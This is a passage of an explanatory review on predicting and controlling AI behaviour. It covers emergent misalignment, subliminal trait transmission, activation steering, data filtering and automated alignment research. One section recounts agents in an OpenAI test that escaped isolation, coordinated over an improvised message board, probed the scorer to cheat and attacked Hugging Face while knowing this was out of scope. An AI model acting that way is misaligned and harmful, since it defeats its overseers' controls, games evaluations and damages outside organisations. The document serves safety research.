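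Stopping training early can still help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code skill before significant misalignment appeared. This is consistent with Zhang's result if the skill levels off while the loss is still falling.

These findings support premise 4 in one respect, since the training examples allow both a narrow solution and a broad one. But inductive bias favours the broad one fairly consistently, so people can learn about this bias and use it to make predictions, even if it surprises them the first time.

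### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), published on the website Intelligibberish, reports that AI safety experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that narrow fine-tuning would have broad effects. The survey covered one striking result, so it doesn't show whether prediction is possible once people know that such effects exist.

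Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted. They used more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception or flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly. On a test set where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance. Models were no better at forecasting their own behaviour.

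A method that divided the problem into parts did better. It combines four numbers, all available before the fine-tuning starts:

- how often this failure has appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, according to a language model that inspects the examples
- the highest such score for any of the 16 failures, which measures how strongly the data push towards bad behaviour in general
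- how often the model already behaves this way

A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then gives the forecast. Chen and colleagues fit the weights on 12 weaker models and tested them on five stronger ones, using new datasets. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, the method assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best directly prompted model. The third number accounted for almost all of the dataset's measured influence. This fits the persona explanation, because a general push towards bad behaviour mattered more than a match in subject.

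This is the clearest evidence against a strong version of premise 5. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internal features, yet it predicts some behaviour that used to seem unpredictable. It is wrong about 30% of the time on the balanced test. Chen and colleagues also measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and it was unclear whether filtering training data with the method helped in open conversation.

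Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal values for each test question, measured before fine-tuning, to predict how harmful its answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions.

### Subliminal learning

Those forecasts all assume that someone who reads the training data can find what is wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that data can pass on a trait with no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue thousands of random number sequences. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favorite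 animal, the student becomes more likely to say "cat". *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also uses number sequences to transmit malicious responses.

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation that requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produced the trait. With the tangent features ∇f(x; θ₀) that define the neural tangent kernel, the teacher's output for an input x differs from the original model's by about Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀). A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference changes its weights by

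η × Σ (Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀)) ∇f(x; θ₀)

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Multiplying this by Δ measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

η × Σ (Δ · ∇f(x; θ₀))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change had no effect on any of the number sequences. This movement can also affect the student's answers about animals. If the student starts from different weights, the sum contains products of two different quantities instead of squares and can be positive or negative. The result concerns the direction of one small step, so it doesn't guarantee a noticeable change in behaviour.

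The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. The effect was weak at low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones and weak again at high ones, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in fine-tuning and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

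*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) conflicts with other findings on subliminal learning. In its experiments, the effect needed neither LoRA nor shared starting weights, and it could pass between models with different architectures and pretraining texts. The experiments used base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further as assistants, so the difference in set-up may explain part of the disagreement.

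*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both models connect it with the same small shifts in the numbers. The two models must start out alike if training on similar data doesn't produce those connections by itself. If it does, separately trained models could share the connections, much as they share some of an item's nearest neighbours. A common starting model therefore makes transmission more likely, but no longer looks strictly necessary.

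The transmitted signal also has some structure. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference often spread to similar colours. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the signal depends mainly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. The paper's own method can identify the trait from the change in the student's weights, even though reading the numbers wouldn't reveal it.

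### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

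The test set-up explains much of why this happened when it did. METR reports that the test's designers estimate 30–40% of the target programs to be impossible to break into in the required way, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents also shared a software store through which they could notice one another, and OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. Still, an impossible task doesn't by itself make an agent attack another company, since the agent could have given up instead.

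Training by reward is a better explanation for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and evaluation code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication had increased in the same way. OpenAI believes this began when agents generalised from tasks on which they were allowed to cooperate. The evidence is the company's own analysis of trends during training. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same tasks.

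Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to an internal feature, but neither investigation did this for the agents' behaviour. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was out of scope, which is evidence that they had represented the limits of their task. As with shape in the image networks, the relevant information was present but didn't determine what the system did. Some learned feature must have carried the habit of cheating from training to the new situation, so representations are part of any full explanation. But on present evidence, the rewards best explain the tendency to cheat, and the test set-up best explains the timing and scale of the behaviour.

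METR's account has limits. The transcripts were so long that its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators' remit also did not include how training had taught agents to collaborate.

The tendency had been visible for weeks. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left a note for other agents in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a message board to move through the network, and that the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. These signs gave OpenAI reason to expect that agents facing unsolvable tasks would communicate and look for ways around their restrictions, though they don't show that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

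## Whether behaviour can be controlled through representations

OpenAI had warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face but didn't correct their behaviour in time. Premise 6 is that behaviour nobody can predict is also hard to control. Control here means bringing about a chosen behaviour, including on new inputs, without unwanted changes elsewhere.

A household thermostat shows that control doesn't always require prediction. Nobody knows in advance when someone will open a window, but the thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating when it falls below 20°C. This works if the thermometer is in the right place, since one in the hall won't detect a freezing bedroom. The heater must also warm the room without causing other problems, and do so before the room gets dangerously cold.

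### How steering works

The most direct way to control a network through its representations is steering, which changes its internal values while it runs. The simplest version has three steps:

1. **Collect internal values.** Researchers run two contrasting sets of texts through the model, such as replies that flatter the user and replies that don't, and record the values at one layer.
2. **Subtract the averages.** The steering vector is w = (average for flattering replies) − (average for other replies).
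3. **Add the difference.** While the model runs, they replace the layer's values h with h + αw, where α sets the strength.

Suppose the layer has only two values, which average (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 2) for the others. Then w = (2, −1). With α = −0.5, the values (4, 1) become (3, 1.5), which should make flattery less likely. A positive α should make it more likely. w can also detect flattery. Multiplying each number in w by the layer's matching value and adding the results gives 5 for the average flattering reply and 0 for the average other reply.

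In work with Anthropic published in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied this to character traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. They called the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, and developers can use the resulting vector to monitor or suppress that trait.

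Some traits are much easier to steer than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure produced no usable vector for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model could work. Traits could also interfere with each other when two were steered at once, so the study concludes that persona vectors are not a set of independent controls.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

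Developers already change a model's behaviour by writing instructions or fine-tuning it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with both methods on two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with up to 144 training examples for each. Every method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated requests.

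A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. A separate test measured how well the methods detected which texts contained the concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

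| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning, best of three kinds | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Direction learned by training on examples | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Subtracting averages detected concepts as well as any method but was poor at adding them. Increasing the steering strength made answers less relevant to the request with every steering method Wu and colleagues used. The score for instructions rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for subtracting averages stayed near 0.24. In a small test of a different kind of steering task, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that steering worked over a narrower range of strengths in larger models.

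The low scores for sparse autoencoders are partly due to poor labels for their features, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that the autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. *AxBench* tested whether a method could add a topic, but safety more often requires suppressing a behaviour. Users can often find prompts that override written instructions, a well-known weakness that *AxBench*'s scores don't capture.

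### Steering during training

Steering a finished model affects all its answers, including those that needed no correction. Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues also proposed, avoids this by adding a steering vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose the training examples have a sycophancy level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce a level of 5. If the vector supplies the 5 instead, the model already matches the examples' sycophancy, so training has little effect on the weights behind it. When the vector is removed, the model returns to a level near 0.

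Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a common task, teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended. Fine-tuning of this kind can also make a model more willing to invent things, because a new fact and an invention are both statements that its earlier training gave it no reason to make. The two researchers then used each kind of steering at the strength needed to bring invention back to its original level:

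| Model | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% | Not affected by steering |
| Fine-tuned, then steered while running | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% | Almost unchanged |

Steering during training was clearly better, though it still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 percentage points. The test of general knowledge was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and can't detect changes in other behaviour.

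Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such changes by measuring how often three models complied with harmful requests. They fine-tuned the models on data that encouraged making things up and used preventative steering to counter this trait. At the highest steering strength, all three models still showed the trait at a level of 70% or more. But compliance on one set of harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in one model, from 72% to 4% in another and from 91% to 6% in the third. The intervention changed refusals far more than the trait it targeted. MMLU scores and the coherence of the answers hardly changed.

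This side effect was desirable, and it may mostly have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which seemed to weaken refusals by itself. Steering against sycophancy had less consistent effects. In the largest model, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 48% on one test but rose from 42% to 59% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences could be noise. They also steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may partly explain why the trait itself changed so little. Their results still show that a vector for one trait can affect another behaviour, and that a test of general knowledge won't necessarily detect this effect.

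### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach to preventative steering. It removes an unwanted concept from the internal values throughout fine-tuning. If the concept has a direction u of length 1, each set of values h becomes

h − (h · u)u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h · u = 2, and subtracting 2u from h gives (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Training then has to fit the examples using other features.

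According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. Researchers must train a sparse autoencoder for each model and interpret its features by hand, and nobody had shown that the method works across a wide range of models.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with several other methods in nine set-ups. The training examples in each showed a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving reckless advice. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards.

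Inoculation prompting depends on a model that can and will follow the instruction, so Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, froze it, attached it to the model during fine-tuning, and then removed it. In one test, the training answers were in French but encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model hadn't learned. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though this training contained no unencoded French words. Inoculation prompting failed here because telling a model to use a cipher it hasn't learned has no effect.

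The adapters gave the best average trade-offs across the nine set-ups, but the margins of error were wide. Versions that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally kept less of the wanted one. This agrees with *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), which concluded that no method had yet prevented emergent misalignment robustly without considerable drawbacks.

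### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also try to stop a network from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training text, then pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which took out about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay.

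The researchers measured the result with biology questions that serve as a safer stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On a version of the test without answer choices in the prompt, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

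Circuit breaking, one of those earlier safeguards, works directly on representations. It trains a finished model so that harmful inputs produce internal values at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to scramble the information. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the safeguard, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Changing how a network uses a feature therefore seems easier to reverse than preventing it from learning the feature.

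Filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt included a passage containing it, as might happen with a web search tool. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. Every combination of defences failed when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which removing toxic and other harmful text sometimes left models less able to resist manipulation. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. This limits what filtering can do about premise 6, because OpenAI's agents seem to have learned to cheat largely from rewards, which filtering pretraining documents would not remove.

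### Automated correction of known failures

If developers can measure a failure, they can search for a correction by trial and error, without understanding the representations behind the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and answering without admitting uncertainty. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours repeatedly proposing and testing ways to train a small open model. Each training run took about half an hour on one chip.

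The agents worked to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 closes half the gap to the maximum. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark. The evaluation also rejected any method that significantly lowered performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

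For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The corrections worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all audits where another AI system tried to provoke the failure over several turns of conversation. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because each person submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

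Three quarters of the agents' methods trained a model on its own answers, typically after selecting the better ones with simple rules. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the agents also edited an internal direction linked to refusing. But most of the corrections didn't require identifying a feature. This is good evidence against a general version of premise 6, because people can reduce many kinds of unwanted behaviour without knowing how a network represents them.

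In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The audit covered only the failures the data was meant to correct, so the two versions may differ more in other respects.

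A decision at OpenAI is evidence on the other side. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Measurement succeeded here, since OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. But the company still had no version it was willing to release, so detecting the failure was easier than correcting it.

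The two cases also involve different kinds of failure. The ten failures show up in short tests, so an agent can try hundreds of corrections, but staying within scope matters most when a model works alone on a long task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that observing failures that appear only after days of such work would take many long runs, and that progress on them may be slower than progress in capability.

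### Inputs that nobody tested

The main objection to all these methods is that success on tested inputs doesn't guarantee success on untested ones. If 3,000 independent test conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a million conversations, and the bound holds only if those conversations resemble the ones tested.

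Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that a model can give almost no misaligned answers to standard questions but many more when the prompt resembles coding examples from its fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the coding examples. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of these answers were misaligned.

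In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The harmless data hadn't removed the bad behaviour, but had made it depend on the context. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after training on insecure code didn't remove the bad behaviour either. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, because prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the behaviour back even if they meant the opposite.

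Each of these triggers resembled the training data, so developers who know what a model learned from can look for failures in similar contexts, which is much easier than searching every possible input. They may still miss a trigger if they don't realise that some of the training data is bad.

The choice of method can also reduce the problem. Riché and colleagues found that the simplest version of their adapter left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting did. Aansh Samyani and colleagues reported a similar advantage for preventative steering in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*. A commenter objected that their tests of emergent misalignment used only eight questions. The commenter added that the misalignment rate in one experiment was 1.4% before any intervention, which makes a drop to zero hard to interpret.

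Another reply is that developers can keep measuring and correcting a model after release. The detection scores in *AxBench* suggest that the model's internal values could help with the measuring, although a detector can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Continued correction is a good answer to failures such as flattery, where one bad reply does little damage, but a poor one if the first failure could be an attack on another company's systems.

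Using AI to do more of the testing and correction may not solve this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some important parts of alignment research are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could then make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone, and developers would be confident in an unsafe model. This is much less of a problem for the ten failures in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, because benchmarks for them already exist.

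*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale while keeping track of the details they leave out. Applied to a neural network, these methods might put an upper limit on how much the features missing from an explanation could change the output. Engineers could then rule out some behaviours without testing every input. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues present this as a research agenda and do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions under which the methods work in physics.
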